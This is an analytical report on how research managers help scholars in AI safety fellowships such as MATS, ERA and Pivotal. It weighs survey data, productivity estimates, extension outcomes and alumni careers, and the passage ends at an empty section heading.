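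Some of the value also came from the manager being someone other than the mentor. One winter scholar wanted a perspective on the research process that was independent of the mentor's, which more time with the mentor couldn't have provided.

### How much scholars can know about their own gains

Scholars can only guess how they would have done without a research manager. A scholar may clearly remember the manager talking them out of an experiment, but can't know whether they would have abandoned it two days later anyway, or whether another scholar would have pointed out the problem. MATS had no comparison group with which to test this.

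People who enjoyed the programme as a whole may also rate each part of it generously, and scholars could easily do this when they rate their manager. An unsigned analysis of MATS data, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), found a similar halo effect in mentors' ratings of their scholars. Mentors scored several qualities separately, but a single overall impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation in scores.

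Scholars' answers also may not have been anonymous. MATS contacted the summer scholar who had written $40,000 to check that it wasn't a typo, so staff could evidently tell who had said what. The scholar confirmed the amount and gave reasons for it, including help choosing a project and support during difficulties. In the winter, 50 of the 63 scholars applied for the extension, so most respondents had some reason to stay on good terms with MATS, although they may still have answered honestly.

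The winter survey was at least not limited to enthusiasts, since 56 of the 63 scholars answered it. By contrast, only 43% of the clients who started with Bye in 2020 filled in her survey, down from 81% of those who started in 2018. Some of the winter answers also describe things that happened, rather than guesses about an imaginary programme. For example, scholars said that their manager set up their cloud computing or helped them realise they were constantly short of sleep. This is good evidence that managers solved real problems, even if nobody can say how many hours each solution was worth.

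The surveys also came too early to show whether the benefits last. In the comments on *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, someone replying for MATS said it was difficult to evaluate a scholar's research and career until 3 to 12 months after the programme, and MATS left that analysis for later. The winter survey did cover research taste, but it too only recorded how scholars felt at the end of ten weeks with a manager.

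In Bye's survey, current and recent coaching clients reported an average of 26 extra productive hours a month, while those who had stopped at least a month earlier reported 11. One group had only 8 answers and the other 14, so the exact numbers mean little. But if research management works in a similar way, scholars may lose more than half of the benefit when they stop working with their manager. Regular meetings would then help mainly by keeping scholars on course, and only partly by teaching them to stay on course alone.

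When a reader asked Bye about running a randomised trial, she replied that she took on every client she thought she could help, which left no comparable group without coaching. MATS is better placed to try such a trial. Some mentors had no research manager in the winter, and MATS could have compared their scholars with the others, though those mentors may have differed in experience or in how closely they supervised.

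A fairer test would start the weekly meetings a few weeks late for a randomly chosen half of the scholars, then compare the research plans everyone writes halfway through. The graders wouldn't need to know which scholars had a manager. A trial with 120 scholars might not detect a small improvement, but it should detect a large one. Scholars in the delayed group would miss only a few meetings.

### An extra scholar's worth of research

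MATS seems to have published only one survey result on research management from more recent cohorts, though it still collects the data. The job description for senior research managers at MATS includes tracking feedback from scholars and mentors and presenting it in a retrospective on each cohort.

The published result is an average gain of 18% per scholar, which Filan cites in the joint account for MATS. Filan multiplies this by about six scholars per manager to get 108%, so each manager would add slightly more than the output of one average scholar. This would be a very good return, because adding an actual scholar would require a mentor, and mentors are scarce.

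The winter survey supports Filan's caution about these numbers. The same calculation gives 84% of a scholar using that cohort's mean of 14%, and 60% using its median of 10%. MATS published the 18% figure without saying which cohort it came from, how many scholars answered or what the median was. The increase from 14% to 18% could reflect better managers, scholars with different needs or a few unusually high answers.

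The mean is the right average for working out total output, but one very large answer can move it a long way. If one scholar out of six reports a gain of 100% and the other five report 2% each, the mean is a little over 18%. At least one scholar has claimed a gain that large, writing in a comment under the joint account that research management, in their case from Heninger, improved their productivity and future outcomes by more than 100%. The scholar could imagine being much more miserable and unproductive without a manager. They had done several research projects before MATS, which gave them something to compare it with, but those projects presumably differed in many other ways too.

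The grant equivalents imply a smaller benefit. At the winter averages, a manager's support would be worth about $10,000 to six scholars and $12,000 to two mentors, or $22,000 in total. MATS now pays research managers in Berkeley at least $130,000 a year, or $25,000 for ten weeks. The comparison is rough because the valuations are from 2024 and the salary is from 2026, and because managers spend part of their time on other work. It also leaves out the value of the research to everyone else, which is MATS's reason for paying. Still, scholars and mentors valued the support at slightly less than the manager's pay, so the decision to hire one depends heavily on how valuable the extra research is.

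Filan's calculation also depends on the number of scholars per manager. MATS's plans for its larger teams allow one manager to have 16 scholars, and that manager would appear to add the output of nearly three scholars. This assumes each scholar still gains 18%, even though the manager has much less time to read each scholar's drafts or prepare for their meetings.

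## The 2024 MATS extension, when mentors step back

The extension that followed the winter 2023–24 cohort gives a better idea than the main programme of how scholars manage on their own. From 1 April to 25 July 2024, 36 scholars continued their projects with less of their mentors' time and almost no timetable. This was closer to running one's own project than any other phase of a MATS fellowship at that time. MATS later published a retrospective on the extension, with Henning Bartsch as its main author.

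### Four months with little structure

Fifty scholars applied to the extension. To get in, they needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own grant, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. Scholars in the main programme had received stipends without having to persuade a funder, but research leads often have to raise money.

About 16 scholars worked at LISA, a shared AI safety office in London, four at FAR Labs in Berkeley, and another 16 remotely. They could start late. Much of the pressure came from external deadlines. Papers for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, were due on 22 May, and papers for an interpretability workshop at ICML, another such conference, were due a week later. Scholars in London also had short talks on Tuesdays, visiting speakers on Thursdays and a trip to Google DeepMind, where they could pitch their projects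 to safety researchers.

MATS offered every scholar a research manager by default. Managers met scholars weekly, helped with conference papers and worked more closely with mentors than in the previous extension, when MATS was still experimenting with the role. The London team grew to two full-time staff, who had about eight scholars each if they managed only those in London, or 16 each if they also covered the remote scholars.

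Alumni advised future scholars to "be ready to be much more independent than in Berkeley". They also suggested arriving with a work schedule and agreeing in advance with their mentor on how much support to expect, because mentors would be around much less.

However, scholars were mostly independent in carrying out a project, and less so in choosing one. They described the main programme as a time for exploring ideas and the extension as a time for finishing experiments and writing papers. One scholar, Sara Price, valued the extra time to explore independently and work with people from other streams, but almost everyone joined the extension to continue research they had begun under a mentor.

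### Why managers helped more

Scholars found research management more helpful in the extension than in the main programme. MATS attributes much of this to mentors being less involved and scholars having to work more independently.

Suppose a scholar studying whether models recognise tests runs an experiment that should separate two explanations, and the result is ambiguous. During the main programme, the mentor would have seen it within a week. Now the mentor is busy until June, though the research manager still asks about the project every Tuesday. The NeurIPS deadline is ten days away, so the scholar must decide whether to repeat the experiment or write up the existing results.

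The manager might ask what a sceptical reviewer would object to and how long a second run would take, then leave the decision to the scholar, who may handle the next such decision alone. Or the manager might say that the result looks good enough to submit. That would also help, but the manager would be standing in for the mentor, and the scholar would be no more independent than before. The scholar would probably praise the manager in a survey either way.

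The explanation MATS gives is at least as consistent with research managers replacing mentors as with scholars growing more independent. Any source of advice becomes more valuable when another becomes less available, whether or not the person receiving it is learning to do without. Some of what scholars appreciated, such as emotional support and accountability, was never mainly the mentor's job. But they also valued help with setting research directions and refining technical ideas, which is much closer to supervision. The best testimony for growth comes from Roman, a scholar who credited a research manager with helping them mature as a researcher and get from "stupid/crackpot ideas" to solid results.

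If scholars were becoming more independent, they should have needed their managers less in July than in April. MATS says that some scholars needed very little support and that managers' involvement varied by person, project and phase, but it doesn't compare the same scholars over time. What happened after the extension is a rough substitute for that comparison. Some alumni got stuck without the programme's structure, and some asked MATS to continue research management and career coaching after the programme. This looks a little like dependence, although the stuck alumni also lacked funding and collaborators, which even a very independent researcher needs.

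The evidence that managers helped more is also thinner than the evidence from the main programme. MATS published no score for the extension to compare with the winter's 7.9 out of 10. It surveyed scholars near the end and got 16 responses, mostly from people based in London, then surveyed and interviewed 18 about five months later. It also interviewed its own staff. MATS's staff profile *Henning Bartsch* describes him as a research manager in London who now leads the extension, so he had a personal connection to the subject. The scholars had experienced both phases, though, so they could compare them directly. But they had also had ten weeks to learn how a manager could help them, which might have made the second phase go better even if mentors had stayed just as involved.

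### Papers and jobs five months later

Nobody dropped out, and everyone worked full-time. Equal numbers of scholars fell short of, met and exceeded their output goals.

About 75% of scholars published their work, whether as a conference paper, a blog post or a codebase. The retrospective gives two figures for peer-reviewed work. Its summary says that 57% of the scholars who published got into a conference, which would be about 43% of all scholars, but a later passage applies the 57% to the whole cohort. If the percentages cover all 36 scholars, the two figures correspond to roughly 15 and 20 people. Even the higher figure is weak evidence of independence, because these projects had started under a mentor who may well have shaped the paper.

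The career figures come from the 18 scholars who answered the follow-up. Eleven of them (61%) were working full-time on AI safety and another four (22%) were doing some safety-related work. Six were independent researchers, four were doing PhDs, and three had no paid position. One had co-founded Decode Research, a new safety organisation, as they had planned to at the end of the extension.

MATS also gives two figures for jobs at existing organisations: 6% at technical safety organisations in the summary, and about 17% at "established orgs" in the main text. That is one person or three. The larger number may include jobs outside technical safety, but the retrospective doesn't explain the difference. (It also dates the follow-up to three months after the programme in one place and five in others. The data are from early December, a little over four months after the end, so five is closer.)

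The co-founder is the clearest example of someone moving towards leadership. The six independent researchers are harder to classify, because several alumni were doing independent research while they looked for a permanent job, and almost all the scholars in the earlier survey had wanted to join an existing organisation. If all six were choosing their own questions, though, a third of respondents were already leading research on a small scale.

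Many scholars had hoped that a frontier AI company would hire them. MATS found no clear case of a scholar who planned to join one and succeeded, though one took a technical job outside safety at such a company. A safety organisation hired another scholar, who thought this probably would not have happened without MATS.

Half the cohort didn't answer the follow-up, so all these percentages could be far off. The true share working full-time on AI safety would be 31% if none of the 18 who didn't answer were doing so, and 81% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but MATS warns that the people who replied may not be typical.

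### Scholars who didn't know what to ask for

Managers were available and approachable, but some junior scholars who had rarely worked with a manager were unsure what to use one for. MATS concluded that managers should be more explicit with these scholars, and more directive where necessary, while leaving scholars to decide how much help to take. The old Scholar Support had a similar weakness, which a weekly meeting only partly fixes if the scholar arrives with nothing to ask.

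Scholars also wanted managers to be more proactive so that nobody was overlooked. Remote scholars, who made up almost half the cohort and had fewer chance conversations, were probably most at risk. Even in London, 17% of those who had signed up for the office hardly used it. Few remote scholars answered the survey at the end of the extension, so MATS may have underestimated how many people were overlooked.

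Scholars also tended to concentrate on the task in front of them, and many would have benefited from a manager who set milestones and worked backwards from conference deadlines. In one case, new scholars set out to extend an earlier scholar's research without knowing that person, and an early introduction could have saved them several weeks. MATS thought a manager who had managed both projects could make such introductions, but that making them across whole cohorts would be difficult.

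The technical problems that held scholars up had more to do with research methods and the details of machine learning than with basic programming. Scholars mostly solved them by trial and error. Some saw this as a natural part of learning to do research, while others wanted technical mentoring or someone to program with.

Career planning was the most serious weakness. Near the end of the extension, scholars' median certainty about their plans was 6.5 out of 10. One group was fairly confident and another was quite unsure. At least 60% worried about whether they were technically ready for the jobs they wanted, some of which asked for three to five years of engineering experience. Managers nudged scholars to think ahead and helped when asked, but MATS had no systematic process for career planning. Several scholars had no good backup when their first plan failed.

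MATS called the three alumni's unemployment a partial failure of how it prepared people to leave. That seems fair. Better coaching could have helped people find out earlier that their first choice was unrealistic, although it could not have created more jobs at frontier companies or solved the visa problems that many scholars from outside the US mentioned.

### What MATS changed afterwards

MATS proposed regular career coaching throughout the extension, with backup plans for everyone and early attention to scholars with visa problems, technical gaps or few options. It also wanted more research managers, a clear guide to what they do, and light structure, such as soft milestones and regular exchanges between scholars. It was less sure about continuing research management after the extension, because this might not be the best use of limited staff.

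The extension has since become longer and much larger. In its call for applications to the next cohort, MATS reported that 75 of the 98 researchers in the summer 2025 programme continued for six months. Extensions now last up to a year, and MATS provides computing and a stipend of $7,680 a month. Scholars therefore no longer need to find their own grants, which was one of the 2024 cohort's biggest worries. But getting into the extension is also no longer evidence that a scholar can convince an outside funder.

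Several of the proposed changes have been made, at least on paper. Holmes's duties in London in 2025 included organising milestones for extension scholars. By July 2026, the extension had its own lead and was recruiting two programme managers, according to MATS's job advertisement *Program Manager* (2026). They were to look after a handbook for scholars, arrivals and departures, milestones and professional development sessions, and to track what scholars did afterwards. They would also organise handovers between research managers, who remain responsible for the relationship with each scholar. Careful handovers should help prevent scholars from being overlooked. Coaching and job placement appear in the advertisement only as a possible specialism, so it is unclear whether every scholar now gets the regular career coaching MATS had in mind.

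Research management has grown as well. In November 2026 MATS listed at least seven research managers in London, compared with two full-time staff in 2024. These managers don't work only on the extension, whose recent cohorts have had 70 to 80 scholars. MATS still expects scholars to work "with high autonomy" by this stage, and *Winter 2026* promises them continued mentorship without specifying how much.

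In the same job advertisement, MATS writes that by the end of the extension scholars typically have at least one publication at a major machine learning conference and have secured their next career step. This would be an improvement on 2024, particularly for jobs. But the advertisement includes no figures, and "typically" could describe a cohort in which 57% published and one in six was out of work.

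Some alumni may now have another option, a Residency of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers that MATS announced in August 2026. MATS said it was meant partly for alumni who temporarily can't join a frontier lab. Advisors review residents' work at milestones instead of supervising it day to day. According to MATS's *How it works*, some residents get help from a placement desk, and all of them get four to eight weeks of light research management after they finish. This support is close to what alumni of the 2024 extension had asked for. MATS will take at most 30 residents a year, and the next ones start in early 2027. Applicants need a substantial body of work, which rules out most of the junior scholars who had the most trouble using a manager in 2024.

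## ERA and Pivotal, where managers help shape the project

A MATS scholar joins a mentor's stream, and the research manager then helps with a project that the mentor has usually proposed or approved. In 2023, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) ran a fellowship in Cambridge that instead accepted scholars who had a research proposal but no mentor. Its research managers hired the scholars, helped them improve their proposals and looked for mentors.

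This gave ERA's managers more say over the research than MATS managers usually have. ERA originally called them "cause area leads" because the fellowship covered AI and other existential risks, which are risks that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

### From proposal to project

Suppose the scholar from the earlier example had gone to ERA with a proposal to study whether AI models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Some weeks before the start, the manager would have read the proposal and asked who would use the results, what success would look like and where the scholar might need help. ERA relied on open questions like these because its managers often knew little about the specific topic.

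The manager then looks for a mentor. One candidate studies the internal workings of models, and another designs safety tests for a government. The scholar might look for signs of recognition inside a single model if paired with the first, or compare the test results of ten models if paired with the second. By introducing the scholar to only one of them, the manager strongly influences the project without formally deciding anything.

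Mentors could still adjust the scope before the fellowship began, and during it they discussed the substance of the research and commented on the results. The manager tracked progress, dealt with obstacles and helped the scholar and mentor communicate, much as managers did at MATS.

ERA estimated how much time a manager spent on each scholar:

| Work | Before the fellowship | Each week | Afterwards |
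|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | 1–3 hours of meetings, 1–2 hours of reading | | |
| Weekly meeting | | 1 hour, plus 30 minutes of preparation | |
| Feedback on drafts and code | | 0–30 minutes | 1–2 hours |
| Career plans and ideas about existential risk | | 0–60 minutes | |
| Informal conversation | | 0–60 minutes in person, 0–30 minutes online | |

The weekly work takes between one and a half and four and a half hours per scholar, which is one to three times Holmes's estimate for MATS. Over ten weeks, that comes to 15 to 45 hours, compared with two to five hours on the theory of change beforehand. The theory of change conversations were the most likely to change what the project was about, but they took only about a tenth of the manager's time. These estimates leave out hiring and the search for a mentor, which probably influenced the research at least as much.

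The early work on the theory of change helped mainly when a project had to change course. A scholar who had written down why the research should matter could see which assumption had failed and start again from there.

Most managers used a template for the weekly meeting, which covered progress on the last set of tasks, current obstacles and goals for the next week. Setting goals weekly exposed unrealistic plans early. Scholars would say that they could write a section in a day, or that they would use code from a software library when no such code existed.

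Managers also commented on drafts, important emails and faulty code. ERA gave them criteria for this feedback, including whether a scholar had clearly explained the reasoning behind a conclusion. Informal conversation took up more time than ERA had expected, especially for managers who were often in the office. Some scholars asked their managers to bring up the project during coffee breaks. ERA assumed that other scholars would find this stressful, so managers talked about work with them only when it came up naturally.

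### What ERA's scholars said

A majority of ERA's scholars answered an anonymous survey after the fellowship. ERA published the main themes without numbers, so "some scholars" could mean two people or ten. It also warned that more critical scholars may have been less inclined to answer. The survey is useful for learning what managers did well or badly, but not for estimating how often they did so.

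Scholars particularly valued managers who were available and took the initiative. They liked getting quick, detailed feedback and having a second person to test ideas on. Several said a supportive manager's questions had improved their plans. Managers also introduced scholars to other researchers and told them about jobs. Some scholars most valued informal conversation with managers about their field.

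Scholars disagreed about how much a manager should push. Some appreciated a hands-off approach, while others wished their manager had reminded them more often of the ambitious goals they had started with. One scholar and their manager had different ambitions for the same project. ERA says this caused no major problems, but such differences are a risk when managers help with the original proposal, because a cautious manager can shrink a project before a mentor has seen the larger version.

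Scholars also disagreed about whether managers needed subject knowledge. Some found that their manager's knowledge greatly influenced the direction of their project, while others had little use for it. Most found it much more useful to discuss the substance of their research with their mentor, though discussing it with their manager also helped.

The case for managers having subject knowledge is stronger at ERA than at MATS. If a MATS manager misses a flaw in a plan, the mentor may still notice it. ERA managers had to judge proposals that might not yet have a mentor, and had to know the field well enough to think of a suitable mentor.

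Some scholars thought their managers were too junior. ERA acknowledged that junior managers were less likely to have expertise that scholars could draw on. It also suspected that their inexperience made the programme feel less professional, with urgent last-minute messages and no standard way of approaching potential mentors. But it wasn't sure that more senior people would have wanted the job.

ERA has since asked for more expertise for at least some posts. In a September 2025 job advertisement, *AIxBio Research Manager(s)*, it expects candidates to have a strong background in biosecurity or AI safety, a deep understanding of the research landscape and connections in the field. Managers still help scholars find and scope their projects. According to another ERA advertisement, *AI Research Managers*, they may also mentor scholars directly. A manager who did that would be supervising research,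 which does not fit the usual division between the two roles.

ERA has also grown a lot. According to its *Careers* page, it has supported more than 200 researchers over six years and now runs at least five programmes a year. Its next AI fellowship lasts ten weeks, from 18 January to 26 March 2027 (*Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*).

### Too short for long-term growth

ERA thought that managing scholars differed from managing permanent staff in two important ways. First, employers want good researchers to stay, so managers have to keep them satisfied for a long time, usually by giving them new challenges as they improve. A fellowship of 8 to 12 weeks leaves less time to discuss or support that growth. Second, ERA had no research agenda of its own, and its managers gave little thought to how one scholar's project fitted with the others, as long as the project seemed useful for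 reducing existential risk.

Both differences limit how well a fellowship can prepare research leads. A lead has to choose questions repeatedly, decide what to do next after each result, and drop a project when something else becomes more important. An ERA scholar practised choosing a question once, with help, and the fellowship often ended before the scholar could find out whether it had been a good choice.

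The method ERA recommended for improving a scholar's skills also suits short-term goals best. The manager and scholar agree on a result and a date, list the available resources and make a plan. The scholar then reports on progress at the weekly meetings. This could work well for learning to write a clear introduction or to estimate how long an experiment will take. Research taste probably develops more slowly, because people have to see how their choices turn out.

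Still, ERA's scholars began with their own proposals and had to explain why anyone should care about them. A fellowship built around mentors' projects can easily leave out that practice, which may be more useful to a future research lead than getting further with a better question that somebody else chose.

ERA's managers hired new people, assessed proposals and found mentors for each cohort, so they saw many projects begin. But they had little opportunity to help one researcher develop over several years, or to keep a team working towards a common goal.

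### Pivotal hands the choice to mentors

Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, used to organise projects much as ERA did. Tilman Räuker, now Pivotal's co-director, was on ERA's staff in 2023, according to Pivotal's *Inside Pivotal*. When Pivotal recruited managers for its early 2025 cohort, their duties included helping to select scholars, refining research proposals and pairing scholars with mentors. They would then meet scholars weekly, support their career plans and organise workshops and talks.

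A scholar from that cohort described the process in *My reflections on doing a research fellowship*. The scholar had a legal background and wanted to study the liability of AI companies, particularly in the UK. After getting an offer in December, they spent the weeks before the February start working with a research manager to choose a direction and find a mentor. Three or four people who seemed suitable weren't available, and the scholar found a mentor only shortly before the fellowship began.

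The scholar then spent the first three of the nine weeks narrowing the topic, meeting weekly with both the mentor and the manager. By this point, the manager was not an expert on the topic and mainly checked that the research process, the scholar's use of time and the project's general direction made sense. The scholar called the meetings with the mentor "absolutely central". So even in this model, the manager's influence over the direction was greatest before the mentor arrived.

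Pivotal changed the order for its next cohort, in summer 2025. Applicants now apply to one or more specific mentors, who are already working on questions a scholar could contribute to. Pivotal argued in *Applications Open Pivotal 2025 Q3 Research Fellowship* that this makes projects well scoped from the start, because experienced researchers have already thought about which contributions would be most valuable. Applicants could still ask Pivotal to find them a mentor, but *2025 Q3 Pivotal Research Fellowship applications open* says this was "no longer our main focus" and recommends ERA to people who want to be matched.

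Pivotal's argument is reasonable, and the liability scholar's search shows another advantage of the new system. Nobody has to spend the weeks before a nine-week programme asking people whether they can supervise a project. But Pivotal published no comparison of projects before and after the change, and a scholar with an unusual idea may find no listed mentor who works on anything close to it.

Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026), in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*, describe weekly support from a research manager, who helps with scoping, obstacles and career planning, alongside a weekly individual meeting with the mentor. Scoping is still needed because a mentor's research direction is usually much broader than a nine-week project. In the running example, the mentor might offer to supervise work on how models behave in tests, and the manager might help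 the scholar decide that three models are enough.

Pivotal has also written a *Guide to Research Management at Pivotal*, which includes an overview of managers' responsibilities. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, whose author managed six research groups in another fellowship, MARS, recommends that overview to readers who want to know what a typical research manager does. The recommendation suggests that someone who has done the job elsewhere doesn't consider Pivotal's version unusual.

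Scholars rated the quality of Pivotal's programme 8.8 out of 10, and its net promoter score was 64. Like MATS's overall rating, these figures don't measure the managers' contribution separately. Häberli and colleagues themselves warn that satisfaction scores are easy to game.

Pivotal gives many scholars more time than ERA's managers had in 2023. Strong projects can continue for up to six months, with further funding and mentorship. In November 2025, *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* reported that about 70% of recent scholars had gone on to an extension. Ogar, who summarised Pivotal's terms for a website that lists fellowships and grants, says that extensions also include continued management and that 70–90% of those who applied for one in the latest cohorts got it.

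Eight months with the same manager could be long enough to see whether a scholar needs less help with a second decision than with the first. But scholars still have a mentor during the extension, and acceptance rates are so high that getting an extension does little to distinguish the most independent scholars from the rest.

### How much say the manager has

At ERA in 2023, a fellow's own research idea was the starting point, and the manager helped to improve it and find someone to supervise it. At Pivotal today, as at MATS, an applicant with their own idea first has to find a mentor with similar interests. Pivotal's applicants complete a section of the application form and a work task for that mentor, so the mentor's research direction affects the project before a manager starts helping with it.

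Pivotal's managers therefore now have about as much say over a project's direction as those at MATS. They can help a scholar narrow a question or argue that a plan won't work, but they usually no longer help choose the field or the project's supervisor. ERA's managers had real influence over both, though they only advised on the proposal.

Scholars may well do better research under the newer system, since an experienced mentor is more likely than a junior manager to recognise a good question. Mentors also get to recruit for work they already care about, which might make them more willing to supervise. But scholars get less practice finding their own questions, and managers get less practice assessing proposals and matching people to projects, which are among the tasks most like a research lead's.

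## Whether MATS scholars go on to lead

The most direct question MATS has asked about readiness to lead concerns research taste. At the start and end of the winter 2023–24 programme, scholars rated how well they could independently iterate on a research direction, for example by updating a proposal, noticing their own confusion or turning away from something unproductive. Rocket and colleagues describe five points on the ten-point scale:

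| Score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 10 | Could be a research team lead |
| 8 | Can typically find and pursue fruitful directions independently |
| 5 | Can tell when they are stuck, but not necessarily find a direction that will give good results |
| 3 | Is not often confident, without help, about when to stop and change direction |
| 1 | Needs significant guidance on direction |

Scholars' ratings rose by 1.35 points on average over the ten weeks. A scholar who began at 5 and made the average gain would have ended a little under halfway to 8. Scholars reported larger gains in technical skill (1.53 points) and in their knowledge of other organisations' research (1.93), which are both probably easier to pick up in that time.

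In the running example, a scholar rated 5 realises that an ambiguous result has left them stuck and takes it to the mentor, while a scholar rated 8 designs the next experiment or drops the research question. The difference between an 8 and a 10 is less clear, because the rating covers only research direction, and someone with excellent research taste might be very bad at managing people.

The self-ratings are also noisy. Scholars couldn't see their first answers when they gave their second, and some rated their skills or knowledge lower at the end, perhaps because they had discovered how much they didn't know. Many would also have improved without MATS. If they hadn't joined, 24% expected to spend the winter on alignment research without a mentor and 13% with one, so more than a third would still have practised making research decisions.

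### What mentors expected

Halfway through the programme, after about five weeks, mentors rated their scholars' taste at 7.2 on average. They already considered the average scholar nearly able to work independently. That probably reflects whom MATS admitted more than what it had taught them. Mentors rated scholars only once, so their ratings don't measure improvement.

Mentors may also have been rating scholars' general quality, and one who liked a scholar's code might well have given them a generous score for taste. Average ratings for technical skill, breadth of knowledge, taste and theory of change all fell between 6.9 and 7.4. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that the halo effect in later cohorts extended even to ratings of commitment to the mission.

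The winter mentors also said what they thought each scholar could probably achieve within a year if they wanted to. Of the 56 scholars they assessed:

- 43 could publish a paper as first author at a top conference
- 23 could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company
- 9 could found a new AI safety research organisation

Only the last of these is clearly leadership. The first author of a paper has usually done most of the work, but may have been working on a mentor's question. A new hire at an AI company normally joins a team that someone else leads. Mentors thought that most of the cohort could do publishable research, but that fewer than one in six scholars could start an organisation.

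The forecasts are hard to check because they were about what scholars could do, and most scholars capable of founding an organisation will choose not to. The follow-up to the 2024 extension, which drew on the same cohort, found one co-founder among 18 respondents, but the mentors could still have been right about all nine.

### Founders and team leads

MATS's 2024 alumni survey covered people who took part before MATS had research managers. In total, 72 alumni of its first four programmes responded, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

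The survey had no question about leading a team, but founders could mention their organisations in an optional question about other outcomes, which about a fifth of respondents answered. They named four new organisations: Apollo Research, Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval. The respondent from Timaeus thought MATS had probably brought its research agenda forward by more than a year, and the one from Cadenza Labs thought the organisation probably wouldn't have existed without MATS. None of these founders had a research manager at MATS.

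MATS's newer figures are less precise. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 75% of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, but most of them could be working on someone else's agenda. MATS usually puts the share of founders at 10%, but what it counts varies. When raising money for MATS's 2026 programmes, Kidd wrote that 10% of pre-2025 alumni had founded AI safety organisations "or teams". In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS said that around 10% of all 446 alumni had co-founded AI safety startups. For the autumn cohort, it again counted only pre-2025 alumni and said that 10% had co-founded startups that were still active.

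These differences affect who counts as a leader, because someone who starts a team inside an AI company fits Kidd's description but not the other two. Ten per cent of 446 is about 45 people, but they may have started far fewer than 45 organisations, since co-founders can come from the same cohort. Founders also move to other jobs. Thomas Larsen, who took part in 2022 and early 2023, founded the Center for AI Policy and is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project.

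MATS doesn't seem to have published a count of alumni who lead teams they didn't found, or who supervise other researchers. It does name some on its website, and Turner and Cloud name others from their own stream, Team Shard:

| Alum | MATS cohort | Later role |
|---|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn | Winter 2022–23 | Chief executive of Apollo Research |
| Jesse Hoogland | Winter 2022–23 | Executive director of Timaeus |
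| Lisa Thiergart | Winter 2022–23 | Research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then senior director at the SL5 Task Force |
| Nina Panickssery | Summer 2023 | Research scientist at Anthropic and mentor in MATS and SPAR |
| Joseph Bloom | Winter 2023–24 | Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute |
| Alex Cloud | Summer 2024 | Researcher at Anthropic and co-mentor of Team Shard |

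This is good evidence that some MATS scholars become research leads, sometimes quickly. Cloud went from scholar to co-mentor in one round. But four of the six took part before research management existed. Bloom and Cloud came later, and it isn't clear from either career what a manager contributed. MATS and Team Shard also chose these names to attract applicants, so the list isn't evidence of how common such careers are.

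### Selection, mentors, peers and money

Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, asked Kidd, who runs MATS, how people become founders. Kidd said many MATS alumni had succeeded partly because they were "overdetermined to be great researchers" and partly because leading researchers recommend them, which helps them raise the first few months of funding. Neither explanation depends on research managers, even though Kidd has an incentive to credit MATS staff.

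The case for selection is strong. MATS admitted 15% of its 429 applicants in winter 2023–24, and some mentors were much more selective. Neel Nanda, who mentored Bloom, trained 30 people for a month and then kept ten, mainly based on a two-week research sprint. Bloom had therefore already outperformed strong competitors at research before he reached the main programme.

Applications also contain information about who will do well later. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* used what was known about scholars at admission to predict who would go on to publish. Given one scholar who published and one who didn't, the models picked the right one about three times in four. This probably overstates their accuracy, because they were tested on the same small groups used to build them. In the two most recent cohorts, people who had published before tended to publish again,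 and the reviewers' score for an applicant's existing publication record was the best predictor.

Comparing scholars who had equally good applications may not isolate the manager's effect, because much of what impresses mentors doesn't appear in an application. In *MATS fellow selection*, information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. If managers gave more time to scholars with unusual drive, or to those who were struggling, the estimate of the manager's effect would include those differences between scholars.

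Mentors influence both scholars' research and what scholars do afterwards. Rocket and colleagues call research under an experienced mentor crucial to developing research leads. Most mentors that winter at least shaped their scholars' choice of project. Cloud's promotion to co-mentor presumably depended far more on Turner than on anyone at MATS.

Peers may matter even more for founders. Hobbhahn says Apollo almost certainly wouldn't have happened without MATS, because founders have to know and trust each other. At MATS, the future founders could see how others worked without committing to anything. A research manager could introduce two people, but they would still need months of working near each other to find out whether they wanted to start something together.

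The effect of money is harder to separate from that of managers. After the winter programme, 42 scholars applied to the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for the extension, and 30 got grants. Someone who was turned down might have had to leave a promising project for an unrelated job. But the research managers had run a workshop and office hours on the research plan, which MATS had designed to resemble the fund's application, and at least one scholar got feedback on grant applications from a manager. If that help won a scholar another four months of research, the grant was part of the manager's effect, and subtracting the influence of funding would remove some of that effect.

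Alumni sometimes mention individual support, but less often than other benefits. MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses, mostly from cohorts that had research managers. When explaining how MATS had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Thirteen named one-to-one support from the MATS team, probably from research managers in most cases.

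Thirteen may be too low, since a manager's lessons in planning experiments could have been counted under "skills". It could also be too high as a share of all alumni, because the people who answered were disproportionately engaged and successful. And the question was about MATS's effect on their careers in general, so an alum could credit a manager with helping them get a job in which they lead nobody.

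### Scholars who gave their mentor less credit

MATS has come closest to separating individual support from mentoring with its summer 2023 finding that scholars who gave their mentor less credit tended to gain more hours from coaching. This held after MATS adjusted for how highly scholars rated the mentor. The same scholars also tended to report more improvement in developing a theory of change.

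The pattern may have explanations other than coaches making up for mentors who aren't very involved. Part of it may be arithmetic. If two scholars get the same help from the same mentor and one also gets excellent coaching, that scholar will give the mentor a smaller share of the credit. Scholars who got little from their mentor may also have booked more coaching, which was optional that summer, or some people may prefer advice on planning to advice on research.

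MATS did not report how strong the correlation was. It probably rests on about 30 answers and concerns the older coaching, not research management. Even a strong correlation would have been about productive hours, and saving an hour on someone else's project does little to prepare a scholar to choose their own project.

The same survey's results on careers are slightly more favourable to mentors. Scholars who gave mentors more credit were more likely to say that having few publications had stopped being an obstacle during the programme. This result has the same problems of interpretation, but employers and funders do look at publication records.

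### Before and after research managers

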